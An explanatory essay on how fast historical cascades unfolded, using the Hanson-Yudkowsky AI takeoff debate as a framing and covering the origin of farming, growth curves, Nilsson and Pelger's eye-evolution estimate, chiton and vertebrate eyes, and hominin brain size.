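# Sudden or gradual: what eyes, farming, industry and other historical cascades show about the speed of change, and how hindsight makes history look directed

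## What counts as a cascade and what counts as a sudden change

A cascade is a run of different developments in which each makes the next more likely. In one common account, farming led to regular trade, trade led to records of debt, and records of debt led to writing. Biologists have described similar cascades in the history of life, and economists have described them in the history of industry. From a distance, a cascade can look like a single sudden change, and writers disagree about whether these sudden changes are real.

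The origin of farming shows how the disagreement can arise. The economist Robin Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), listed it among history's "abrupt, seemingly unheralded transitions". The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, in Eurozine's *How to change the course of human history* (2018), argued that it no longer makes sense to speak of an "agricultural revolution". Yet the two sides hardly differ on how long the change took. Hanson allowed "a few millennia", and Graeber and Wengrow wrote that moving from wild to farmed food usually took about three thousand years.

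Hanson's description and Graeber and Wengrow's can both be correct, because they compared the same three thousand years with different things. Hanson compared them with the growth of the hunter-gatherer economy, which he estimated had taken about a quarter of a million years to double in size, so the whole switch took little more than 1 percent of one earlier doubling. Graeber and Wengrow looked at the people involved. Three thousand years is about 150 generations, and during that time many communities planted in some years and lived off wild food in others, so nobody alive at the time would have noticed a revolution.

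Some of the disagreement is about facts, and definitions can't settle that part. Brown (2018), in *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering*, describes a debate going back to Darwin over whether crops in the Fertile Crescent arose quickly in one area or slowly across many. Prevailing opinion has regularly shifted between the two views.

### Cascades, cycles and insights

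The habit of comparing such cases owes much to a debate about artificial intelligence. In late 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, debated whether an AI able to improve itself would do so very quickly, in a long series of blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson compared the arrival of such an AI with the arrivals of humans, farming and industry, which he treated as three "sudden growth speedups" similar enough to guide expectations about a fourth. Yudkowsky objected to the list itself, because he thought that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading very nearly settled the argument in advance. The only past event he would compare to self-improving AI was the origin of life, and only in size.

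A disagreement about method lay behind this. Hanson used categories from research on economic growth that thousands of people had tried out on many events over decades, and he thought Yudkowsky needed to justify using his own categories instead. Yudkowsky wanted to know what had caused each speed-up before treating it as analogous to another, so he sorted the causes in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

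Yudkowsky's account of cascades starts with search. Natural selection, or a population of inventors, tries out changes close to what already exists and keeps those that work. The effort may stay constant while the number of good changes within reach varies greatly. Suppose a searcher tests 100 possibilities a year, and one in a thousand works. A success comes every ten years. If that success makes new possibilities available, and one in a hundred of them works, the next successes come yearly. If one of those leads to possibilities of which one in ten works, successes come ten times a year. Output has risen a hundredfold with no extra effort. Yudkowsky described this as our ancestors falling up the stairs while "walking at a constant rate". In *Life's Story Continues*, another of his 2008 posts, he distinguished this effect from those of more resources and a more efficient search method, which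 also raise the pace. He thought that changes in the search method, such as the evolution of sex, were rare, and that most of the pattern in the fossil record came from one innovation making others possible.

*Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) models a similar idea mathematically. Each of *N* people has a small, fixed chance *P* of making a major invention in each time step, so the expected number of major inventions after *t* steps is *PNt*. Each major invention makes a batch of minor tools possible, and these soon follow in a burst. People can also combine major inventions. Each new one can pair with all the earlier ones, so the expected number of useful combinations grows with the square of time, as ½(*PN*)²*ct*², where *c* is the chance that a pairing is useful. The total number of tools therefore rises in steps, and faster over time on average, even though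 each person's chance of making a major invention stays the same.

The number of tools eventually levels off, because people in the model also forget tools, and losses come to match gains. The largest jumps come from rare inventions that raise this resting level, such as a farming technique that feeds more people or a writing system that slows forgetting. In the version without combinations, the resting level rises with the square of the population, so an invention that lets the population grow by 40 percent roughly doubles the number of tools. These jumps do not quite fit the picture of walking at a constant rate, because more people do more searching. Kolodny and colleagues also chose the size of such changes partly to make their graphs easy to read. Their simulation shows that a burst in the record needs no outside cause, such as a change of climate or a genetic change in the brain, but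 it does not show which real bursts arose in this way.

A cycle is a cascade in which the same step repeats, with each round's output feeding the next. The standard example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split further atoms. Hanson described a loop in which one kind of tool helps to improve a second, the second a third, and the third the first. He thought such loops were common in the history of technology but usually short-lived, and that at most three had been strong enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. Because every round of a cycle resembles the last, an observer can count the rounds and measure the gain on each. Other cascades are harder to measure because each discovery happens once and differs from the rest, so there is no common unit for how many discoveries it takes to produce the next one. Yudkowsky at first supposed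 that economists had not studied this question, until readers pointed him to a branch of economics called endogenous growth theory.

His third term, insight, means one piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His example is calculus. He also imagined creatures that lack the insight of general addition. They evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, until the special cases cover nearly everything they meet and general addition would no longer bring any advantage. The ribosome, which assembles proteins in cells, may be the closest thing to an insight in biology, because it could make far more kinds of protein than the first cells with ribosomes needed. Insights can lead to other insights, but they do not cycle, so repeating what Newton did would not produce a calculus twice as powerful.

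Cascades are easy to recognize only afterwards, which is the weak point in this scheme. Yudkowsky himself called predicting them "a very difficult sort of problem". Every outcome has some chain of events behind it, and a chain found by working backwards from the outcome is poor evidence that each link made the next more likely. Cases where the early links appeared several times would be better evidence, because we could count how often the later links followed.

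### What "sudden" can mean

In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson counted a change as sudden if it finished in much less time than the earlier economy took to double. This rule is reasonable, but its results seem odd if one forgets that it is relative. The shift to farming took three thousand years, yet it easily counts as sudden because the earlier economy took a quarter of a million years to double. A change of the same length starting from the farming economy, which he estimated doubled every 900 years, would count as slow.

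Development time and spread time also need to be measured separately. Development time is how long a new thing took to go from its first working precursor to its mature form, and spread time is how long it took to reach most of the places or populations that eventually had it. According to *Schrödinger's What is Life?*, farming and cities spread over thousands of years and new electronic gadgets spread over months, and the slow spread of farming consisted of many communities each going through its own revolution. If a hundred villages each took up farming in a single season, one village every thirty years, a historian of any one village would report a sudden change, while a historian of the region would report a steady transition lasting about three thousand years.

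A jump in level is also different from a change in growth rate. Suppose two people each have 100 dollars in the bank at 2 percent interest. One inherits 50 dollars, and her balance then keeps growing at 2 percent. The inheritance causes a discontinuity, meaning a jump in a measured quantity. Its size is about twenty years of progress, because 2 percent interest would have taken that long to add 50 dollars. The other person inherits nothing, but her bank raises her interest to 4 percent. Her balance never jumps, but after 21 years it has overtaken the first person's, and its lead grows every year after that. Hanson's claims about farming and industry concern changes in growth rate, so searching for jumps in level would be a poor test of them.

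These points have been confused especially often in discussions of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* says that people who argue for a "slow" or a "fast" takeoff often mean something quite different from what their listeners assume. Many used "slow" to mean smooth. As *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out, a smooth rise may well finish at an earlier date than an abrupt one, because AI starts contributing to AI research sooner.

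### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Yudkowsky explained exponential growth with a wheelbarrow. A laborer who pushes it at constant speed covers equal distances in equal times. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially, which means it increases by a constant percentage in each unit of time and every doubling takes equally long. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling is quicker than the last.

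The table follows two invented quantities that both start at 1 and both take a hundred years to reach 2.

| Size | Exponential: year reached | Exponential: years for this doubling | Hyperbolic: year reached | Hyperbolic: years for this doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 8 | 300 | 100 | 175 | 25 |
| 16 | 400 | 100 | 187.5 | 12.5 |
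| 32 | 500 | 100 | 193.75 | 6.25 |

The hyperbolic column follows the formula 200/(200 − *t*), where *t* is the year. Its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, from half a percent a year at size 1 to one percent at size 2. The value grows without limit as year 200 approaches. No real quantity can do that, so any real hyperbolic trend must eventually break off or slow down.

Hyperbolic growth is hard to classify as sudden or gradual. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of world output over the last ten thousand years, which it treats as roughly hyperbolic. One could call the curve continuous, because a single rule describes all of it, or discontinuous, because on a scale of millennia output seems to jump suddenly at the industrial revolution. The essay follows the AI researcher Paul Christiano in calling such curves fast but continuous, and keeps "discontinuous"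 for a switch to a new pattern of growth. This rule is sensible, but applying it to history requires knowing whether one formula really fits the whole record or whether several simpler ones fit it better.

### How the measure and the time window change the picture

If a valley's population doubles every thousand years, it grows from 1,000 people in year 0 to 1,024,000 in year 10,000. On an ordinary graph, the line looks almost flat for the first seven thousand years, by which time it has reached an eighth of its final height. Half of the total rise comes in the last thousand years. On a logarithmic graph, where equal distances up the page represent equal multiplications, the same figures make a straight line. If we end the ordinary graph at year 5,000 and enlarge it to fill the page, the stretch between years 4,000 and 5,000, which looked flat before, looks like an explosion. The apparent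 explosion always comes at the end of the period the graph covers.

A different measure can turn the same growth into a real step. Suppose the valley gets its first city when it reaches 500,000 people. The number of cities stays at zero for almost nine thousand years and then becomes one. Coarse dating can make a sudden change look gradual. If harvests triple in a single year, halfway through a millennium, an archaeologist who can date finds only to the millennium will see average yields of 1, 2 and 3 in successive millennia.

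The valley's figures are fairly close to real ones. World population has multiplied by about 1,200 in the 11,000 years since farming began, according to *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, though much less evenly than the valley's. The choice of measure matters in the real case too. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a study of 200 cemeteries that found a "relatively abrupt" rise in births after the change to farming; in the Levant, the estimated number of children per woman rose from 4.5 to 10. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* finds that crop domestication usually took millennia, and raises the question of when in that process the population grew.

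Change tends to look slower when it is measured over a longer interval. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) found this pattern in 573 rates of change in artifacts such as projectile points, pots and houses, and in 503 rates for the bodies of animals. His fitted line for artifacts gives a typical change of about 2.2 percent over one year and about 42 percent over a thousand years. If an artifact grew by 2.2 percent every year for a thousand years, it would become more than a billion times larger. The actual change is far smaller because changes reverse and there are limits to how large an artifact such as a pot can get. Archaeologists usually measure recent change over shorter intervals, which tends to make it look faster, and Perreault thought this explained at least part of the apparent speeding up of technology towards the present.

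O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that measurement error could explain the same pattern in biology. A rate is the measured change divided by time, and the measured change includes some error. If two pots have exactly the same width and a ruler is out by one millimeter, the pots seem to have changed by a thousandth of a millimeter a year when they are a thousand years apart, but by a tenth of a millimeter a year when they are ten years apart. To see how much of the pattern this could explain, O'Meara and Beaulieu shuffled the measured changes at random among the time intervals, which removed any true relation between the two. In their largest collection, 5,886 observations of body size, a curve fitted to the real data accounted for 86.9 percent of the variation, and curves fitted to the shuffled data accounted for 85.6 percent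 on average. They did not test artifacts, but the arithmetic applies to any quantity that people measure with error, so a claim that change has accelerated towards the present is weak until someone has compared intervals of equal length.

### Step time

Step time is the time one round of a feedback process takes. For inherited traits it is a generation, for grain it is the time from one harvest to the next, and for a chain reaction it is the lifetime of a neutron. If each round adds a fraction *g*, a quantity doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) rounds. With a gain of 1 percent per round, that is about 70 rounds, whatever the process. For yearly harvests, 70 rounds take 70 years, and for human generations of 20 years they take 1,400 years. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes complete 70 rounds in just under a day. A process can therefore be fast in calendar time because each round adds a lot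 or because the rounds are short, and readers cannot tell which from a graph of the result.

Perreault therefore compared rates of change both in calendar time and per generation. Animals that breed within months can change quickly in calendar time, and his fitted lines for animals and artifacts meet at intervals of about a month. Per generation, human technology changed faster than animals over every interval. People breed slowly but can alter their tools at any time, which gives them some of the speed of a short-lived species. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky similarly contrasted natural selection, which takes hundreds of generations to do anything, with a programmer, who can design a complex machine in an afternoon. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* also measures suddenness in generations, describing human population growth as "abrupt and rapid" because it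 went from low to high density in relatively few of them.

A cascade has no single step time, because its steps differ from one another and several thousand years may separate one from the next. Even so, before anyone calls any historical case fast or slow, it is worth establishing what one round of feedback consisted of and how long it took.

Whether the past had a direction is a separate question from how fast it changed. Eyes, brains, farms and factories may have been stages on the way to something, or they may only look that way to people looking back. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it, gives some reason to suspect that they only look that way.

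## The evolution of complex eyes

The eye has long been the standard example of an organ that seems too complex to have evolved in small steps. Charles Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray in 1860 that it still gave him "a cold shudder". He took comfort from living invertebrates with simpler eyes, some just lumps of pigment and others cups without a lens. In the 1990s, as Zimmer (2026) recounts in The New York Times, creationists were claiming that natural selection would need many billions of years to produce an eye, longer than life has existed on Earth. Dan-Eric Nilsson, a neurobiologist at Lund University in Sweden, found the claim so annoying that he decided to calculate the time himself.

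In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) calculated that an eye could evolve in a few hundred thousand years. Writers on evolution have repeated the figure since, usually without stating the assumptions behind it.

### From a flat patch to a focused lens

The calculation begins with a flat, round patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent layer in front and dark pigment behind. It ends with an eye like a fish's, in which a round lens focuses a sharp image on a curved retina. Nilsson and Pelger looked for a route between the two on which even the smallest change would let the eye detect more spatial detail. They drew eight stages and measured the distance from each to the next in steps of 1 percent, such as making a pit 1 percent deeper or an opening 1 percent narrower.

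| Stages | Main change | Steps of 1 percent | Generations (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The flat patch sinks into a shallow pit | 176 | 35,000 |
| 2 to 3 | The pit deepens into a hemisphere | 362 | 72,000 |
| 3 to 4 | The rim starts to close over the cup | 270 | 54,000 |
| 4 to 5 | The opening narrows to a pinhole | 225 | 45,000 |
| 5 to 6 | A weak lens forms in the opening | 192 | 38,000 |
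| 6 to 7 | The lens grows stronger and rounder, and an iris forms | 308 | 61,000 |
| 7 to 8 | The lens becomes a sphere and focuses the image on the retina | 296 | 59,000 |
| Total | | 1,829 | 364,000 |

Each cell in the flat patch receives light from every direction in front of it, so all the cells respond in much the same way and the animal learns only how bright its surroundings are. When the patch sinks into a pit, the walls shade each cell from some directions. By stage 3, a cell at the bottom receives light from a cone 90 degrees wide. Even making the pit 1 percent deeper helps slightly, because it narrows the cone to about 89.4 degrees.

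Deepening the pit sharpens the image most at first. Later, narrowing the opening helps more, eventually producing a pinhole eye like that of the nautilus, a relative of the squid. But a pinhole sharpens the image only by shutting out light. Halving its width cuts the light by three-quarters, and at some point the image becomes too dim for the cells to pick out any detail.

A lens solves this problem because it collects light over a wide opening and still brings it together on the retina. It can develop gradually. Clear material already fills the cup, and if the protein in one part becomes slightly more concentrated, light bends slightly inwards there and the blur on the retina shrinks. The refractive index measures how strongly a material bends light. In the model, the index at the center of the lens rises from 1.35, which is close to that of water, to 1.52.

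### From steps to generations

To convert steps into generations, Nilsson and Pelger used a standard formula from the study of breeding:

*R* = *h*² × *i* × *V* × *m*

Here *R* is the change in a trait from one generation to the next, and *m* is the trait's average size. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the breeding animals' advantage that their offspring inherit, which Nilsson and Pelger set at 0.5. The intensity of selection, *i*, is how many standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) the breeding animals differ from the population average. The variation, *V*, is the standard deviation as a fraction of the average. They set both *i* and *V* at 0.01.

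Suppose the pits in a population are 100 micrometers deep on average. The variation of 0.01 means their standard deviation is 1 micrometer. The animals that breed then have pits averaging 100.01 micrometers, and their offspring, which inherit half the difference, average 100.005. The average pit has deepened by 0.005 percent in one generation. Selection this weak would be very hard to notice. The effect would be the same if the animals with the shallowest pits, about one in every 300, left no young.

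The changes compound, so 1,829 steps of 1 percent multiply a quantity by 1.01¹⁸²⁹, or about 80 million. At 0.005 percent growth per generation, the same increase takes 363,992 generations, or about 199 per step. Many small aquatic animals breed once a year, so the whole change would take about 364,000 years.

The 80 million comes from treating all the changes as if they stretched a single length, one after another, and no real part of the eye grew that much. Counting the changes in sequence makes the estimate longer, because in a real animal the pit could deepen while the lens was getting stronger.

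If selection were ten times weaker, with *i* at 0.001, the estimate would rise to about 3.64 million generations. A tenfold cut in heritability or variation would do the same. A tenfold error in the total amount of change would have little effect. Multiplying by 800 million instead of 80 million takes only about 46,000 more generations, because under exponential growth every tenfold increase takes the same number of generations.

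However, errors in the rates compound. If two of the three numbers were ten times too high, the eye would need 36 million generations. If all three were, it would need 364 million, which at one generation a year is about two-thirds of the time since the Cambrian Period began, some 540 million years ago. The conclusion that there was plenty of time therefore survives one or two large errors, but the figure of 363,992 generations is only a rough estimate. Nilsson told Zimmer that it was "not precise in any way at all". *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application*, by Chang, Abalusi and colleagues, presents a tool that lets users vary the assumptions and compare the results with the fossil record. Their preliminary analyses supported the original conclusion.

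### Criticisms of the calculation

In *River Out of Eden* (1995), Richard Dawkins described Nilsson and Pelger's work as computer modeling, and many others have called it a simulation. Their paper contains only some optics and the sum above, with no simulated animals, mutations or deaths. David Berlinski, a critic of Darwinism, made this mislabeling one of his main complaints in his essay *A Scientific Scandal*. In his reply, Nilsson agreed that people had cited the paper wrongly but rejected Berlinski's other criticisms.

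A simulated population might run out of useful mutations or stop at a shallow pit. Neither could happen in Nilsson and Pelger's calculation, because they chose a route that improved vision all the way and assumed that selection and variation never stopped. They estimated how long the change would take under those conditions, but not how likely the conditions were or whether a lineage with a light-sensitive patch would usually end up with a lens.

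Berlinski also asked what the 1 percent was a percentage of. For most parts of the eye it was a length or a width, and for the lens it was the concentration of protein. Somebody else could reasonably have measured the parts differently, but the time is proportional to the number of steps, so twice as many steps would only double the time.

More seriously, the model covers only the shape of the eye and the strength of its lens. Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, distinguished four processes in eye evolution: changes in molecules, structures inside cells, cell types and the shape of the organ. The breeding formula suits shape, because many genes affect it and a population contains almost every intermediate value. It suits molecules much less well, because most mutations in a protein do nothing or do harm. Selection therefore has few useful variants to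 choose from, and the formula omits the time spent waiting for one to appear.

Complex eyes evolved partly by reusing what was already there. Some proteins that bend light in lenses also protect cells from stress, so the lens did not need an entirely new material. The calculation starts with a patch containing cells that already respond to light, so it does not explain their origin. It also leaves out much else that eyes needed, and Chang and colleagues point to the nerve circuits required to use an image. *Retinal oxygen supply shaped the functional evolution of the vertebrate eye* proposes that a shortage of oxygen also limited the eyes of early vertebrates, and that extra blood vessels later allowed thicker retinas, which improve vision.

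### What animals use eyes for

Constant selection for sharper vision is perhaps the least realistic assumption. A sharper image helps an animal only if the animal can act on the information. Nilsson's 2009 paper therefore describes the evolution of vision as a series of increasingly demanding tasks.

At the simplest stage, cells measure only how bright the surroundings are. An animal can use this to set its daily clock, judge its depth in water or, if it burrows, detect that it has reached the surface. Dark pigment on one side of a cell makes it respond more to light from some directions than others, so the animal can swim towards the light or keep itself upright. Several shaded cells pointing in different directions give a coarse image, good enough for steering around objects. Sharp images come last and let an animal chase prey, spot predators and recognize mates.

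Nilsson calculated how much light these tasks need. Narrowing a cell's field of view from 180 degrees to 25 degrees cuts the light it receives by a factor of 42. Cells can make up for some of this loss by folding and stacking the membrane that holds their light-catching pigment. Each double layer of membrane absorbs at most a thousandth of the light, but a human rod cell contains about 1,300 stacked discs. Without stacking, even daylight would be too dim for a simple cup eye to form an image. With stacking, each cell's field of view can narrow to about 10 degrees before the light becomes too dim. To narrow it further, the eye needs a lens, which can collect up to 100 million times as much light as a single cell.

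This is a cascade because each innovation makes the next one useful. A lens would do little for an animal whose cells could not yet form a coarse image, nor would stacked membranes for a cell that only tracks day and night. Nilsson found that such a cell could detect moonlight without them.

The cascade can stop partway, however. Many invertebrates have eyes with a clear filling but no lens, probably because nothing they do requires sharp vision. Box jellyfish have lenses but only a ring of nerve cells instead of a proper brain. According to National Geographic's *Inside the Eye*, one species uses some of its lensed eyes to avoid the mangrove roots it swims among. Nilsson and Pelger's model population would never have stopped at any of these stages, which is another reason to read their result as the time eye evolution would take without interruption.

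### Four origins of vision in chitons

Testing the calculation requires eyes that evolved recently enough for biologists to date their origin. Some of the best examples are in chitons, marine mollusks with eight armored plates on their backs. All chitons have aesthetes, tiny sense organs in the shell that can respond to light but cannot form an image. Some species also have eyes in the shell, of two very different kinds. Shell eyes are up to 145 micrometers wide and have a lens made of shell material, and an animal has hundreds of them. Eyespots are patches of pigmented light-sensitive cells, 20 to 35 micrometers wide, under a clear piece of shell, and an animal has thousands. A single eyespot cannot form an image, but the whole array gives the chiton spatial vision.

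In *A morphological basis for path-dependent evolution of visual systems*, Varney, Speiser and colleagues (2024) used DNA to build the most complete family tree of chitons so far and fossils to date its branches. They found that vision had evolved independently at least four times, twice with shell eyes and twice with eyespots, always from ancestors that had only aesthetes. Eyespots did not evolve into shell eyes, although arranging them by complexity would suggest that they did.

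The number of slits in the shell seems to have determined whether a lineage could evolve shell eyes or eyespots. Nerves from the sense organs leave each plate through slits at its edge. The ancestors of these lineages had about eight or nine slits in the front plate. Most living species with shell eyes still have ten or fewer, while every species with eyespots that Varney and colleagues examined had at least 14. The extra slits evolved before the eyespots did. In the genus *Chiton* and its nearest relatives, the common ancestor probably had 12 or 13 slits and no eyespots, and some of its living descendants have up to 16 slits and still no eyespots.

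This is an example of path dependence, in which earlier events restrict which later outcomes are possible. The slits had nothing to do with vision when they multiplied. Later, when aesthetes also became denser in some lineages, those with many slits could evolve eyespots and those with few could evolve shell eyes. No known chiton has a visual system in between. Biologists had shown path dependence mainly in laboratory experiments on microbes and proteins, and chitons are a rare natural case with several independent origins to compare. But there are only four origins, and the pattern alone cannot prove that having many slits makes shell eyes impossible.

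Varney and colleagues also compared the timing with Nilsson and Pelger's estimate of 363,992 generations. They found that eyespots in *Chiton* arose within seven million years. Assuming three years per chiton generation, they wrote that the model would allow a visual system to evolve in two million years. But 363,992 generations of three years come to about 1.1 million years. Seven million years is therefore more than six times the model's figure, rather than three and a half times, though still within a factor of ten.

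The agreement is weaker support for the model than it looks. Seven million years is the gap between two points on the family tree, and the eyespots could have evolved in a small part of it. Nilsson and Pelger's figure is also an upper limit, and two upper limits can hardly contradict each other. The model also ends with a lens, which eyespots lack. Shell eyes would be a better test, but the tree dates each of their two origins only to a window of about 50 million years. The chitons do show that working vision can evolve in a small fraction of the history of animals, and can do so more than once.

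### The longer history of vertebrate eyes

Varney and colleagues cite an estimate that vertebrate eyes took about 30 million years to evolve, which they describe as the only published figure for how long an eye actually took. Other evidence gives a similar interval. *Evolution of vertebrate retinal photoreception* suggests that the ancestors of vertebrates may have had only simple light-sensing organs about 550 million years ago, like those of living lancelets and sea squirts. The oldest known vertebrate fossils with eyes are about 518 million years old.

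At one generation a year, 30 million years is about 80 times as long as the model's estimate. Some of the difference may come from the nerves and proteins that the model omits, and some from the scarcity of fossils. Selection may also have favored sharper vision for only part of the time. Two studies published in 2026 also suggest that the vertebrate eye did not follow a simple path from light-sensitive patch to lens.

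The first concerns fossils of myllokunmingids, jawless fish about an inch long from southern China. In *Four camera-type eyes in the earliest vertebrates from the Cambrian Period*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined two species, both about 518 million years old. Each has a large dark spot on either side of its head and, between them, two smaller spots that earlier researchers had taken for nasal sacs. All four spots contain melanosomes, the grains that carry the pigment melanin. According to a summary in Sciency Thoughts, *Did the earliest Vertebrates have four eyes?* (2026), the small spots are less than a quarter of a millimeter across, and both pairs contain oval, lens-like impressions. Lei and colleagues concluded that the animals had four image-forming eyes, and that the middle pair became the pineal complex, which in most mammals is a gland deep in the brain that helps control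 sleep.

The pigment and lenses together are good evidence that the middle pair were eyes, since a nasal sac has no use for a lens. But Tetsuto Miyashita of the Canadian Museum of Nature questioned whether so many prominent eyes on one head made sense, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Earliest Known Vertebrates Had Four Eyes*. Jane Reeves of the University of Manchester thought the finding fit well with her team's discovery of complex eyes in jawless fish from Scotland. Those fish lived about 75 million years later, however, so they provide little evidence about the middle pair.

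Lei and colleagues found both oval and cylindrical pigment grains in one of the two Chinese species. But *Melanosome evolution shaped sensory biology and terrestrial adaptations in early aquatic vertebrates* (Cirtina, Carazo Del Hoyo and colleagues, 2026) reported no cylindrical grains in the eyes of a living lamprey or of fossil jawless fish from the Carboniferous Period, and inferred that this shape evolved later, in the ancestors of jawed vertebrates around 445 million years ago. Both findings could be right if lampreys and their relatives lost the cylindrical grains, or if they evolved twice. Cirtina and colleagues sampled only one living jawless species, so a loss is hard to exclude.

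In February 2026, George Kafetzis, Michael Bok, Tom Baden and Nilsson proposed that, before these fish evolved, the ancestors of vertebrates lost a pair of eyes and later evolved a new pair from what remained. In their account, a small worm-like ancestor stopped swimming between 560 and 600 million years ago and settled on the seabed, where it filtered food from the water. It no longer needed its paired eyes and lost them, but it kept a single middle eye, a group of light-sensitive cells on top of its head that tracked day and night and helped it stay upright. When its descendants began to swim again, cups formed on either side of this middle eye. The cups moved to the sides of the head and became the retinas of modern vertebrates, while the rest of the middle eye became the pineal complex.

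The main evidence comes from the light-detecting cells of living animals. In insects and squid, the cells used for vision hold their pigment in tiny finger-like folds. The rods and cones of vertebrates are built from modified cilia, the hair-like projections found on many cells. An early version of *A median eye origin of the vertebrate retina explains its unique circuitry* points out that other animals usually have light-detecting cells of this second type near the middle of the head, where they do not serve vision. The vertebrate retina contains descendants of both types, connected in layers. The hypothesis explains this by supposing that the middle eye already had both.

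One outside expert, the Berkeley computational biologist Karthik Shekhar, called the idea compelling but told Zimmer that "the jury is still out". He suggested comparing cells in the pineal gland and the retina across many species, because a shared origin should have left deep similarities between them. Baden's group has started doing this in zebrafish. Nobody knows what the lost eyes were like. Nilsson said in Lund University's *One‑eyed creature gave rise to our modern eyes* that they could have been anything from light-sensitive cells to simple image-forming eyes.

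The Chinese fossils do not quite match this account, which begins with one middle eye. They appear to have two middle eyes with lenses. Nilsson speculated that the ancestors of vertebrates had duplicated their entire set of genes and that the extra copies gave rise to extra eyes. *Vision and retina evolution* had already proposed that such duplications allowed the side eyes and the pineal complex to diverge. This explanation would reconcile the two findings, but so far it has little independent evidence.

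These complications make it risky to arrange living eyes from simple to complex and treat the result as history. *Cis-regulatory basis of sister cell type divergence in the vertebrate retina* used the simple retina of the hagfish, an eel-shaped jawless animal, as evidence of what an early vertebrate retina looked like. But *Pigmented anatomy in Carboniferous cyclostomes and the evolution of the vertebrate eye* describes a fossil hagfish with pigmented eyes, which suggests that living hagfish have poor eyes because their ancestors lost better ones. It is similarly risky to read Nilsson and Pelger's eight stages as a record of events. Nilsson and Pelger chose the lens eye as the end point before they counted the steps, so their sequence could not include losses or detours.

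The detours also make it harder to say how long the vertebrate eye took to evolve, because the answer depends on which of several possible precursors one starts from. If the filter-feeding ancestor lived 560 million years ago, about 42 million years passed between its patch of cells and the four-eyed fish. Starting from the first light-catching proteins would give a much longer time, since those arose before the ancestors of jellyfish and of vertebrates separated.

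Even so, all the estimates of the time needed to build an eye from a light-sensitive patch are short on a geological scale. On a one-meter-wide chart of the 540 million years since the Cambrian began, the model's 364,000 years would take up less than a millimeter, the chitons' seven million years 13 millimeters, and the vertebrates' 30 million years less than six centimeters. On a human scale, the same changes are very slow. At the model's rate, with one generation a year, a pit would deepen by about 0.4 percent in an 80-year lifetime, and by about 16 percent over the three thousand years that the change to farming took.

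## Human brains and the growth of culture

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split between five and seven million years ago. Chimpanzees use simple tools and keep a few local traditions, while humans have built cities and flown to the Moon. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, people who expect AI to advance in a jump usually cite this case as evidence. It suggests that a small change in an ape's brain can have enormous consequences in a short time by evolutionary standards.

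### Yudkowsky's chain of causes

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky explained the difference as a cascade that occurred in the human line but never started in chimpanzees. He began with an ape that could model others, or roughly predict what they wanted or would do. In the human line, modeling others led to better models of oneself. Self-modeling supported recursion, the ability to place one thought inside another, as in "she thinks that I know where the food is". Recursion made language possible, and language led to politics. People who could outwit their rivals did better in politics, and eventually people preferred witty mates, which favored intelligence still more.

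Yudkowsky called this "an unoriginal guess" and ended the list with "or something", because fossils rarely show the order of events. The starting point is reasonable, since biologists can study how living apes respond to one another. The steps from self-modeling to recursion and from recursion to language are guesses, because self-modeling and recursion leave no fossils.

There is some indirect evidence about language. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key 2026) reviews research on hominins, the human line since its split from chimpanzees. The frontal lobes, which include an area important for speech, began to take on a more human form after 1.7 million years ago. In experiments, people learn to make stone tools better when someone teaches them, especially with words. Making the more advanced tools also activates brain regions involved in language. But this evidence points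 to toolmaking as a cause of language, and toolmaking is not in Yudkowsky's chain. *The mystery of language evolution* questions even that connection, arguing that people could make quite complex stone tools without modern minds. The title of *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (2025) gives a date of 135,000 years ago, but this is the latest that language could have arisen, and it could be far older.

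Researchers have debated for decades whether politics, outwitting rivals and the choice of witty mates help explain human evolution. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, list these hypotheses among about two dozen explanations. They regard all three as possible sources of a pressure that keeps growing, since cleverer rivals require cleverer responses. But they point out that there is no accepted way to measure cooperation in extinct species, and political cunning is surely no easier to measure.

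### How brains grew

Brain volume is much easier to study because a fossil skull preserves the space the brain filled. The figures below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* and *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

| Hominin | Approximate date | Brain volume (cubic centimeters) |
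|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | 7 million years ago | 350 |
| *Australopithecus* | 3 million years ago | 450 |
| *Homo habilis* and similar species | From about 2.5 million years ago | 500–750 |
| *Homo erectus*, except the earliest | From about 2 million years ago | 900–1,150 |
| *Homo sapiens* at its largest | Late Paleolithic (Old Stone Age) | 1,499 on average |
| *Homo naledi* | Alive at the same time as Neanderthals | 465–610 |
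| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–50,000 years ago | 430 |

The last two rows show that some hominins still had small brains long after others had evolved large ones. Human brains have also shrunk a little since the end of the last ice age.

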